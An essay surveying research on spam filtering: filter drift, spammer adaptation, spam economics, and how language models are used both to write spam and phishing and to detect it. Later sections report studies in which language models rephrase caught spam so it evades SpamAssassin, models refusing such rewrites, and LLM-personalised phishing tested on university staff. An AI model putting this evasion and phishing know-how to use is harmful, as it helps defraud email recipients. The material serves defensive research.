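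The public TREC collections are a poor guide to drift. To build the 2006 English collection, the organisers took legitimate messages from the web, added spam all collected in May 2006, and altered the spam's headers so that the dates matched. The messages were in order, but the spam had had no time to evolve. The private collections are better evidence because each came from one person's real mail. To compare two periods for one of these people, known as X, the organisers drew a sample of mail from 2005–2006 with the same size and share of spam as an earlier collection from 2003–2004.

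### What happens to a filter left alone

In 2007, researchers from Microsoft and the TREC track reported that they had run old and new learning filters on old and new email. The age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters did, but filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. These findings are close to what the case for retraining predicts, since spam had changed but a filter trained on current examples could still keep up.

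The summary included no figures for either finding. Martins da Cruz and Cormack later measured the effect of old training mail. They used the mail of two people, X and another recipient called J, and always tested the filter on the most recent month. They trained a logistic regression filter on one month's mail at a time, starting with the month just before the test month and moving back. They defined error as the chance that a randomly chosen spam message would get a lower spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

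For mailbox X, the error was 0.02% with the freshest training mail. It rose tenfold to 0.2% with mail about six months old, but was 0.1% with mail a month older than that. For mailbox J, the same program's error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, a difference small enough to be chance. Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that, contrary to common belief, a filter does not always need recent training mail.

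They also found that a careless update can be worse than none. When they gave the filter X's new spam but kept his old legitimate mail, it caught nearly all the spam but blocked a lot of legitimate mail, because it had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. Deleting the dates from the messages did not help. The researchers then trained the filter to sort new mail from old and found that it relied on clues such as server names, software versions and the switch to summer time.

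Once they had removed these clues, they could compare the effects of old spam and old legitimate mail. For X, a filter trained on old spam and new legitimate mail did nearly as well as one trained on new mail of both kinds, and much better than one trained on old mail of both kinds. Over those months, changes in X's legitimate mail hurt the filter more than changes in the spam. J's mail did not show this pattern, and for much of the period old spam did slightly more harm than old legitimate mail.

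These results show much less decline than the 2007 warning about mail a few weeks old would suggest. A comparison that replaced only the spam would make filters seem to age faster than they do, which might explain part of the difference. Spammers also had less reason to tailor their messages to X or J than to a large service.

In J's mail, a filter that saw only the headers did almost as well as one that saw everything, while a filter that saw only the body did much worse as its training mail aged. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggested that spammers changed the text and appearance of their messages but kept sending them through botnets in much the same way. If so, evidence about the sender goes out of date more slowly than evidence about the words, as supporters of sender reputation would expect.

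Retraining helped. The filter did best when the researchers kept adding both new spam and new legitimate mail. When they added only new spam, it missed less spam but blocked more legitimate messages.

A laboratory attack produced a larger fall and recovery. In *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024) trained a neural network on the Enron collection, where it sorted 98% of messages correctly. They then used a program that replaces words in a message with synonyms until the filter misclassifies it. Accuracy fell to about 70% on a mixture of altered and unaltered messages. After three rounds of retraining on altered messages, it rose to 88% with one method and 96% with another. But the same program altered the messages for both training and testing, so the retrained filter was tested against an attack it had been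 trained on.

### How fast spammers react

The 2007 summary also reported that some techniques at Hotmail worked well on a broad range of past mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of their release. Tests on stored mail cannot show this adaptation, because spammers sent that mail before they faced the new filter. A technique can therefore pass every such test, even with the messages in chronological order, and fail soon after a provider starts using it.

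Some techniques last longer. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a rule that detected an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of a large collection of spam received between January 2004 and May 2005, and no legitimate mail. The rule stayed effective for a long time even though anyone could read it. Mailing software writes that line automatically, so many spammers may not have known that it identified their messages as spam, or been able to change it.

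### Old filters on new spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, looked at a much longer period. They ran each of six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that an archive had collected since 1998. They switched off blocklists and other online checks, so the results depended on rules about the messages themselves.

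The rules introduced in each version except the newest matched less and less spam after that version's release. The January 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65% of 2006 spam, but for less than 30% of 2007 spam. The researchers took this as a sign that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods. That may be right, but developers write rules to catch spam they have already seen, so the rules would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer ever looked at them.

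Calais Guerra and colleagues then grouped the messages by which versions caught them. The table shows the share of each group that each version marked as spam.

| Share of all spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

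When the groups are weighted by size, the 2002 version caught about 30% of all the spam in the archive and the 2009 version about 87%. Much of the archive dates from after 2002, so the old rules did badly without updates. However, the largest group was what the researchers called "classical" spam, which even the oldest version often recognised. This group still made up about 20% of the archive's spam at the end of the period.

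The smallest group is the most surprising, because the newest version caught none of it. Most of these messages came from before 2002, and the developers had probably dropped the rules against them once such messages became rare. The group had begun to grow slightly again by 2010. Discarding old rules to make room for new ones gives spammers a reason to return to old tricks.

The study did not include legitimate mail, so it cannot show whether the newer versions caught more spam partly by blocking more of everything.

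### Did spam get harder?

The 2007 summary left open whether spam was getting harder to filter or whether spammers were "simply rotating from one technique to another". Filters needed steady improvement if spam kept getting harder, but a simple learner with enough memory and fresh examples might have been sufficient if spammers were rotating among known tricks.

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the rapid change of spam was a myth. He ran SpamAssassin on 2,500 spam messages from Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all his spam since late 2000, and used a statistical method to reduce the results to two underlying patterns. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, the pattern that stayed the same over time carried 70% of the information, and the one that changed carried 16%. Juntunen cited the analysis on a SpamBayes mailing list when another developer warned against testing filters on old mail.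 But the patterns came from SpamAssassin's existing rules, so the analysis would have missed any new trick that matched none of them.

In a 2006 study, Pu and Webb tracked individual spam tricks in the same archive that Calais Guerra and colleagues later used. Of the 495 SpamAssassin tests they considered, 48% detected tricks that died out, 13% detected tricks that persisted and 39% showed a mixed pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 other spam messages in *Spam Construction Trends* and found that 51% of tests detected tricks that died out, 31% detected tricks that persisted and 18% were mixed. Pu and Webb had not published their exact method of sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Their method also counted tricks that had hardly ever appeared as extinct, which probably inflated the 51% figure.

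Spammers did not always give up a trick once filters could detect it. In the study of six versions, subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began checking for them, but subject lines with characters the email standard does not allow rose from 1% to 5% despite a rule against them. Some spammers may not have known about the rule, and others may have found that its points alone were not enough to block their messages.

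Wang, Irani and Pu extended the record to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, using 5.1 million messages from the archive. Several features rose and fell repeatedly. The share of messages containing links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012, with low points in 2006 and 2011. A single topic, which the researchers labelled business news, was the most common before 2004, but the leading topic changed often after that. The average number of machines a message passed through rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013.

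Wang and colleagues concluded that spammers had become more sophisticated, but the repeated peaks fit rotation better because they show old forms coming back. The longer routes are the best evidence of steady change in one direction. However, a longer route does not necessarily make a message harder to filter, and the study did not measure how well any filter worked.

The archive may also not represent spam in general. Fewer than 5% of its messages contained pictures in any year, although Symantec estimated that image spam briefly made up about half of all spam. Three of these studies rely on this archive, so their results may be skewed in the same way.

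The evidence up to 2007 favours rotation for ordinary spam, mainly because newly trained filters did about as well on recent mail as on older mail. But rotation cannot explain everything, because the rules of 2002 to 2004 almost entirely missed the second group in the table, and image spam defeated word filters in a way that no earlier trick had.

Recent work on a related problem found that detectors lost accuracy quickly. Some malware generates large numbers of domain names through which hijacked computers can reach the person controlling them. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three detectors of such names on one year's data and tested them on later years up to 2025. Those trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got much worse within one or two years. Retraining on fresh data restored their accuracy for a while, which suggests that the names had changed without becoming harder to detect.

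### A measurement that could decide

If spam keeps getting harder to detect, a newly trained filter should miss more of it each year. If spammers instead rotate through the same tricks, newly trained filters should do equally well every year, and a filter trained on many years of mail should beat one trained only on last month's.

A researcher could test this by training the same learner on each month of a long record and testing it on every later month, with the same amount of training mail and the same limit on false positives. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of neural networks that does not deal with spam, uses a similar grid to draw what it calls a forgetting curve:

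score at gap g = average, over every training period i, of the score on period i + g

Averaging over many periods separates the effect of the model's age from the difficulty of any one period. To settle the dispute about spam, the researcher would also keep the gap between training and testing at one month and track the score from year to year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter trained in 2010 misses 2% of the next month's spam, 10% of the spam in 2012 and 4% in 2014. The fall from 10% to 4% would suggest that spammers had gone back to old tricks. If a filter that was retrained every month missed 2% throughout, spam would have changed without becoming harder to catch. If it missed 2% in 2010, 4% in 2012 and 8% in 2014, spam would have become harder to catch even for a filter trained on recent examples.

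Tests of how quickly a filter goes out of date would all have to use the same proportion of spam, because some common measures of accuracy fall when the thing to be detected becomes rarer, even if each case is as easy to recognise as before. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) illustrates the problem with data on fraud. Retrained models beat a frozen one in every period, but their performance still declined, and the frozen model's steepest fall came when fraud also became rarer.

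Existing email collections cover too little time to show how quickly a filter goes out of date. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes one version of a test in which filters get feedback on only the first 10,000 of 75,419 messages, so the rest can show how a filter performs after feedback stops. But the messages cover just three months.

A large provider could also measure deliberate evasion by running a new filter for a month, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and then switching it on. Any decline in accuracy during the first month would come from new scams and changes in ordinary mail, because spammers would have nothing to react to. If the filter got worse much faster after the switch, and the same thing happened with several other filters, the difference would measure how quickly spammers adapt.

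## Was it the filters that held spam back, or the economics of spam?

In all four explanations, the defenders held spam back by recognising it or making it expensive to send. But spam may have stayed manageable because it paid badly and depended on a few suppliers, in which case even mediocre filters might have been enough. The effects of filtering and economics are hard to separate, because how much spam earns depends partly on how much of it gets through the filters.

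### The spammer's sum

A spammer's profit on a mailing is

messages sent × (share that reach an inbox × chance that a delivered message leads to a sale × income per sale − cost of sending one message)

Most of the published figures come from the study of the Storm botnet. Some of Storm's hijacked computers relayed the operators' orders to the machines that sent the spam. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the orders so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded visits and attempted purchases for 26 days.

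| Stage | Pharmacy campaign |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Value of the orders | $2,731.88 |
| Spammer's commission, at 50% | about $1,366 |
| Market price of sending, at $80 per million | about $27,800 |

A spammer who had hired someone to send these messages would have spent about $20 for every $1 earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves. If so, their main cost would have been the work of two or three good programmers. Storm also sent messages that tricked people into installing its malware, and these succeeded much more often. In one campaign, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program. The researchers estimated that this could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day,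 so the operators could replace machines in the botnet almost for free.

The researchers warned against applying their rates to other spam, and 28 sales is a small sample. But they thought the profit might be small enough for new defences to hurt spammers. The orders came to only $7.86 per million messages, so a fee of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the campaign's entire revenue. Hearn opposed charging for email because free worldwide communication is valuable and many companies send bulk mail that people want, but few companies would mind paying so small a fee. A bigger problem is that a botnet sends from other people's computers, and their owners would get the bill.

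### How much did the filters take away?

Filters were partly responsible for the poor return. The researchers had Storm send the same spam to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760.

If every recipient's filter had been as good as Gmail's, fewer than 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox. The researchers counted 10,522 visits, so nearly half of those messages would have had to produce one. Some people may have clicked on links in their spam folders, but most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or none. The researchers found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

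Blocklists also helped. Of the 40,864 bots that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Most domains accepted a smaller share of a bot's messages after the bot was listed.

Response rates also varied by country, and were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Where people responded more to the pharmacy messages, they usually also responded more to the malware. Kanich and colleagues therefore attributed the differences mainly to the quality of filters and users' knowledge of spam rather than to demand for the pills.

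At the market price of sending, the campaign needed about 570 sales to break even, 20 times as many as it got. If filters and blocklists removed at least 95% of the messages that people would otherwise have seen, they could account for the whole shortfall. The large webmail providers removed far more than that. This assumes that each extra message would have been as likely to produce a sale as the ones that got through, which is doubtful in an inbox full of spam. Still, if the filters caused much of the loss, low profits and filtering are not competing explanations for what held spam back.

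### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that this cut six major botnets off from the servers that controlled them. The hijacked computers still worked but no longer received instructions.

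After the McColo shutdown, Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. When McColo briefly got back online through another provider, its bots soon started sending spam again, so there is little doubt that the shutdown caused the drop. No filter had ever reduced the amount of spam so quickly. But Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) cites Google's finding that spam was back to its earlier volume by the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), a study of a security company's reputation data, found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but also a recovery in total volume.

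The shutdown made much less difference to the mail that reached people. *McColo and SPAM* (Bergman, 2008), a post to a mailing list for network operators, gives figures for one mail system. Before the shutdown, the system received more than 200,000 messages a day and accepted about 1,000. In early December it received 50,000 a day but accepted about as many as before, so it had already been blocking nearly all the mail that disappeared.

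Other reports of the decline ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus said the low figures probably came from some organisations counting spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. Clayton found something similar at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Messages stopped by a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

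McColo's botnets had evidently been sending a lot of spam that simple checks could stop, which fits Hearn's view that botnet spam was the easiest kind to filter. The shutdown shows that the volume of spam depended on a few suppliers. But if suppliers had also determined how much spam reached people, Bergman's users should have noticed a large improvement. His figures come from only one system and do not separate spam from legitimate mail among the messages it accepted.

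### Three banks

Spammers also needed a way to collect money. In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the spam business from the link in a message to the delivery of the goods in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the shops behind them. Most spammers worked on commission for sales programs that ran the shops, took the payments and arranged for suppliers to ship the goods. In one purchase, a botnet sent a message linking to a website hosted in Brazil, a bank in Azerbaijan handled the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

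A shop that takes Visa or MasterCard needs a bank to accept the payments, and the records of a card payment identify that bank. "Click Trajectories", a 2011 paper, identified the banks behind 76 purchases and found only 13. It estimated that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam it studied.

These banks were much harder to replace than anything else the sellers used. A domain could cost less than $1, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10, but opening an account to take card payments required checks by several companies. Even providers that specialised in risky businesses needed at least five days and held back some of the seller's money in case of problems. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank.

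Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served these shops. Investigators could find a seller's new bank with a few test purchases, probably faster than the seller could open another account. Defenders rarely have that advantage over links and addresses. The researchers expected political difficulties, partly because selling the goods might be legal in the countries where the sellers' banks were based.

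Some companies tried a narrower version. According to Krebs on Security (2012), drug and software makers whose trademarks the shops had infringed used data from test purchases to complain to Visa. Visa then warned the seller's bank that it could be fined. One person in the trade complained that barely half of the payments from some countries were going through in a couple of sales programs. That suggests the pressure hurt sellers, but it does not show how much less spam anyone sent.

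Spammers' dependence on banks is weak evidence against crediting the filters with holding spam back. In late 2010 the banks were still processing the payments, and Levchenko and colleagues concluded that pressure from the card companies was not yet strong enough to stop the trade. Because nobody had effectively attacked this weakness, it cannot explain why email had stayed usable until then. The 95% estimate also covers only medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Phishers who steal passwords and spammers who promote shares do not need a bank to accept card payments.

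Companies still go after the people behind spam. In June 2026 Google sued a group it accused of sending 2.5 million fraudulent text messages in two weeks, with links to fake websites. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) appeared four days after Google filed the case, too soon to report any measured effect. Google was also working with phone companies to block the messages, so even a clear drop in their number would have been hard to attribute to the lawsuit alone.

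### Can better filters lead to more spam?

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, a 2009 article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that better filters make spammers send more. The argument treats readers' attention as a limited resource that spammers share, much as fishing boats share a stock of fish:

1. Every spam message uses up some of the recipient's attention, which makes other spam less likely to get a response.
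2. A filter blocks spam from everyone, so a message that gets through arrives in a less crowded inbox and has a better chance of earning money.
3. Starting to send spam is cheap, so the higher return attracts more of it until the extra profit is gone.

The weak point in this argument is that a higher return on each message that arrives doesn't necessarily mean a higher return on each message sent. Suppose a new filter blocks 99 of every 100 spam messages. The spammer still has to send all 100, so the average return on each one rises only if readers become more than 100 times as likely to buy from the one that arrives. That might happen if people had been getting so much spam that they ignored all of it, but it is much less likely once they get only a few spam messages a day. The argument works better for a spammer with a new way past the filter, who can reach inboxes that the filter has cleared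 of other spam.

Spam did increase while filters improved, as the article points out, but a simpler explanation is that spammers became able to send more. When Graham considered whether they would send more to make up for filtering, he answered, in a line Brunton quotes, that "Spammers already operate at capacity." Botnets then raised that capacity enormously. An operator who pays almost nothing for an extra message has good reason to send as many as possible, whether or not filters are improving. McColo's shutdown supports this explanation, since spam volume fell when spammers lost capacity and recovered within months.

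More spam also does not mean that the filters have failed. According to the article, they had kept junk in people's inboxes to a tolerable level, but everyone pays to carry and block the rest, and no amount of spending on filters will end the contest. But Rao and Reiley thought that spam would have cost Americans much more if companies had not spent money on anti-spam technology.

The article proposes corrupting the spammers' information instead. Providers could create many realistic fake email accounts and have some of them respond to spam, so that spammers would waste money on customers who did not exist. Something similar was already happening on a small scale. Automated visitors, including security researchers' programs, made 87% of the page requests on Kanich's copy of the pharmacy, although none tried to buy anything.

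### From selling pills to stealing accounts

Graham had hoped that filters would put spammers out of business. According to Brunton, filters ended spam as a respectable sales business and, together with new laws, left it to criminals. Ordinary sales language became a liability because filters recognised it. With fewer messages getting through, each success had to bring in more money. A successful fraud could earn thousands of dollars, where an ordinary sale might have earned $5 or $10.

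The figures from Storm show why fraud could be profitable even when selling pills was not. At one sale per 12.4 million messages and $80 per million, a spammer would spend about $1,000 on sending for each success. The spammer would lose money on a $49 commission for a box of pills but still profit from a fraud that brings in $3,000.

According to Hearn, spammers began turning to account theft around the middle of 2010, once Gmail's defences had made older techniques unprofitable. The websites they had hacked to host their links turned out to be a good source of passwords. Because a stolen account came with a good reputation and trusting contacts, a spammer could make money from far fewer messages.

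This is the best evidence that the defenders changed the economics of spam instead of merely benefiting from them. Neither the McColo shutdown nor pressure on the banks easily explains the move to account theft, because spam had recovered from the shutdown more than a year earlier and the banks were still handling the payments that autumn. But Hearn was describing the success of a team he had worked on, and he gave no figures for what spammers earned before and after. His claim also covers only Gmail. The billion links that Levchenko and colleagues collected in the months just after the change show that plenty of spammers were still trying to sell pills. Gmail's sign-up checks also put pressure on spammers by raising the price of accounts, so the mail filter was only partly responsible.

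## What language models changed for spammers and for filters

A fraud that earns thousands of dollars justifies more work on each message than selling a box of pills does, but until late 2022 a person had to do that work. Graham had expected filters to keep working because no software could rewrite a sales pitch in ordinary language. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is an AI model trained on large amounts of text and able to write and interpret language. Spammers could now use software to rewrite any message in seconds, and filter makers could use it to work out what a sender wanted the reader to do.

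### How much spam language models write

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular email, but almost no email sent before ChatGPT's release can have come from a language model. If a detector labels one of those earlier emails as machine-written, it is almost certainly wrong. Hao, Tran and colleagues, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, used this to test three detectors in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025). They collected hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025, measured the detectors' false positives on the oldest ones, then ran the detectors on the rest.

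All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release. According to the most precise one, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025, but only 14% of the business email compromise, a fraud in which someone typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The difference makes sense if these fraudsters write to a few carefully chosen people, because a language model would save them little time.

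These are shares of the mail that Barracuda caught. If machine-written messages get past filters more often than human-written ones, the true shares are higher. They are also shares of messages, not of spammers, so a few large operations could account for much of the rise.

Spammers mostly used the models to improve their English. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that the machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed about as much urgency. Some of the machine-written messages were reworded copies of one message, apparently sent to test which wording got past filters and attracted the most clicks. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Hao's conclusion that attackers are improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack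 strategies".

This fits Liberman's explanation better than Stross's prediction. Liberman thought spam was crude because better writing cost more than it earned, and the writing improved once it became almost free. The software did not come out of the contest with filters, as Stross had expected it would. Filters can't simply block machine-written text, because many honest people now use the same tools to write their email.

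### Rewriting spam that a filter had caught

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested whether rewording old spam gets it past SpamAssassin. They started with 2,399 messages from SpamAssassin's public collection and kept only those the filter caught. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, rephrase the text while keeping the links. For comparison, they tried replacing only the suspicious words with milder ones.

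The researchers' summary compares a success rate of up to 73.7% for rewriting with a maximum of 0.4% for word replacement, but the two figures come from different versions of the test. The researchers kept the messages' original headers, except for the addresses and the date, in one version and removed most of the headers in the other.

| | Most headers kept | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
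| Caught before any change | 1,457 of 2,361 | 189 of 2,091 |
| Got through after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
| Got through after rewriting | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

Without the headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before the language model rewrote it. The few messages it caught must have had very suspicious wording, which the language model then removed. With the headers, SpamAssassin still caught nine out of ten rewritten messages. Rewriting was much more effective than word replacement both with and without headers, but it did not change the evidence in the headers.

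The test is probably better evidence about written rules than about learning filters, because Josten and Weis used SpamAssassin's default settings and do not describe training its word filter on sorted mail. The spam was also almost 20 years old.

GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite about a fifth of the messages, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Refusals protect recipients only if spammers can't use another model, but many capable models can run on a spammer's own computer.

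Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per message. At that price, a different text for every recipient would cost $1,700 per million messages, about 21 times the $80 it cost to send them when the Storm botnet was active. If 1,000 recipients shared each text, the cost would fall to $1.70 per million. Senders of cheap bulk spam can therefore afford thousands of versions of a message, but not a new one for every recipient.

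Other tests differ on how much rewriting helps spammers. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, cite a study in which Gmail, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint and several simple machine-learning models all did markedly worse on phishing that a language model had paraphrased. But Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, found almost no effect on filters they trained. One of these, a logistic regression filter that counted words and was trained on human-written phishing, caught 91.7% of phishing rewritten by language models and 89.8% of other human-written phishing.

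The training mail may explain the difference. The study that Berjawi and colleagues cite used an old public collection of phishing, so its filters may have been trained on the original messages and lost that advantage when the wording changed. Hakim and colleagues ensured that no test message was a rewritten version of a training message. Their filters had to learn what phishing messages have in common, and enough of those features evidently survived rewriting for the filters to detect them. A filter that only compared a message's words with those of known phishing did much worse, catching 27.2% of the rewritten messages.

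Bowers imagined a tool that would revise a message until a filter accepted it, and researchers have since built similar programs. These programs need a filter to test against, so they work best against public ones like SpamAssassin, and they give large providers another reason to keep their scores secret. They improve only the text of a message, not the reputation of its sender or links.

### Phishing written for one reader

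Language models also let a phisher write a different message for each person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), on more than 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their software looked up public information about a person and used it to write a suitable email, such as an invitation to a conference. Other employees received a general message, and a researcher wrote 100 personal messages by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

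| Type of message | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Personal, written by language models | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 24.2% |
| General, written by a language model | 3.7% |
| General, written by a person | 4.1% |

Personalised messages from the language models therefore got almost three times as many clicks as general ones. Part of that gap arose because the software could write personal messages only to people with public information online, while most people who got a general message had none. The researchers also sent general messages to about 600 people who did have public information. On average, about 6.8% of recipients clicked on the machine-written messages and 4.9% on the human-written ones. Among similar people, then, personalisation raised clicks by about half over the machine-written general message and doubled them over the human-written one. Each of the six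 comparison groups had only about 100 people, so these averages are rough.

More information did not make the messages more effective. Targets in the top third by profile length clicked least, at 6.3%. The researchers found that, given a lot of material, the models paraphrased it and kept less closely to the details that would have made the messages feel personal.

Each personalised email cost about three cents, or $30,000 per million. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in less than $8 in orders per million messages, so nobody will sell pills this way. But a scam that earns $3,000 would pay for 100,000 of these emails. At a 10% click rate, the scammer would break even if one click in 10,000 succeeded. Cheaper writing therefore favours fraud, which spammers had already been moving towards.

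The university's filter was set to let the messages through, so the click rates do not measure how well it would have blocked them. When the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of the messages, it flagged one. This is strong evidence that a well-written personal message can get past an ordinary commercial filter the first time it appears.

The study is weaker evidence about what would happen as a campaign continued. The researchers had told staff to delete suspicious messages, and the links led to harmless training pages, so the senders had little chance to acquire a bad reputation. A real attacker who wrote to thousands of people at one institution would give some of them a reason to complain. Czybik and colleagues note that they reused the names of their invented senders across many messages, so filters could have used those names as a reliable signal for blocking the campaign.

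### What a language model adds to a filter

A word-counting filter scores a message by how often each of its words has appeared in spam. A language model can assess the whole request. In the message about overdue rent, it can identify a request to send money to a new account, which is common in fraud, and take into account that a landlord would normally have another way to confirm the change. It can also check whether the request fits the sender. A message supposedly from a bank is suspicious if it directs replies to a free webmail address, even if every word in it is ordinary.

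In the simplest arrangement, the operator gives the model an email and a question about it. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model sees no labelled examples first. Hakim and colleagues asked their model whether the message was an attempt to steal passwords, money or personal information, or to get the reader to open something malicious. The model had to return a probability from 0 to 100, a verdict and a one-sentence reason.

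This comes closer to general reasoning than anything in earlier filters, but it is hard to be sure that a message is unlike those in the model's training text. That text probably includes warnings about common scams and may include the public email collections researchers use for tests. The model also has no information about this tenant and landlord unless the provider gives it their earlier mail.

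*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early experiment in which four popular models were good at detecting malicious intent, even when it was not obvious. They were sometimes more accurate than people, but often slightly less so.

### Gmail's language models

Google was using a language model in Gmail by 2024. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that the company trained it on phishing, malware and spam. The model alone blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

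As with RETVec, Google did not publish the rates behind the 20% figure. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, so the 20% must refer to one part of the filter or to mail that is harder to classify. Google also gave no figure for false positives.

The number of reports a model can review may matter more. Zink and his colleagues once had to read customers' complaints themselves and work out what the messages had in common. A model that can review a thousand times as many reports can do much of that work, although users still have to notice and report the spam.

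Shortly before Black Friday in 2024, Google added a separate model to supervise its other AI defences. When one of them flags a risky message, the supervisor evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply. Wen reports that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, despite a surge in email traffic. He attributes the drop to all the features added over the preceding year, so it doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

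Google's results also do not isolate the effect of general reasoning. The first model learned from a huge amount of labelled spam, so it may have caught more because it could understand unfamiliar messages or because it learned familiar ones better. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test models that have had no such training.

### Untrained models on newer mail

The test by Hakim and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They imagined an organisation that cannot train a filter on its own mail, for example because of privacy law. It trains on old public collections instead, and sets the threshold to block 1% of the legitimate mail in them. They ran the filters on a 2025 collection of phishing and legitimate email, some written by people and some by language models. They also tested filters trained on other messages from the 2025 collection, and two language models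 that had no training on sorted mail.

| Detector | Legitimate mail flagged | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained on old mail | 22.9% | 98.2% |
| Embeddings, trained on old mail | 20.2% | 99.7% |
| Word counts, trained on 2025 mail | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| Embeddings, trained on 2025 mail | 1.6% | 93.6% |
| Untrained language model (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.7% | 56.4% |
| Untrained language model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.2% | 83.7% |

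An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. All the trained filters in the table use logistic regression.

The filters trained on old mail failed because legitimate mail had changed. They still gave most phishing higher scores than most legitimate messages, but the scores of legitimate messages had risen too, and many were now above the threshold. A hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate messages a day would have had about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found a similar problem in mailbox X, where old legitimate mail did more harm than old spam.

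Llama avoided this problem because it had never learned what legitimate mail looked like in one particular collection. That is an advantage for an organisation with no labelled mail of its own. But training the other filters on fresh mail closed most of the gap. A filter that counted words, using methods known since the 2000s, caught slightly more phishing than Llama did, though with more false positives. Another trained method, which compares each message with its nearest matches in phishing and legitimate mail, caught 91.6% of phishing with 1.0% false positives. Llama caught 83.7% when the researchers set its threshold to allow 1% false positives.

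On this evidence, general reasoning can replace retraining when no current examples are available, but it does not outperform retraining when they are. The test covered only phishing, and the messages lacked full headers, so none of the detectors could use reputation. About two thirds of the phishing originally set aside for testing closely resembled an older public collection. The researchers removed messages that resembled the filters' training mail, but they could not remove such messages from Llama's training data. Newer language models may do better than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024.

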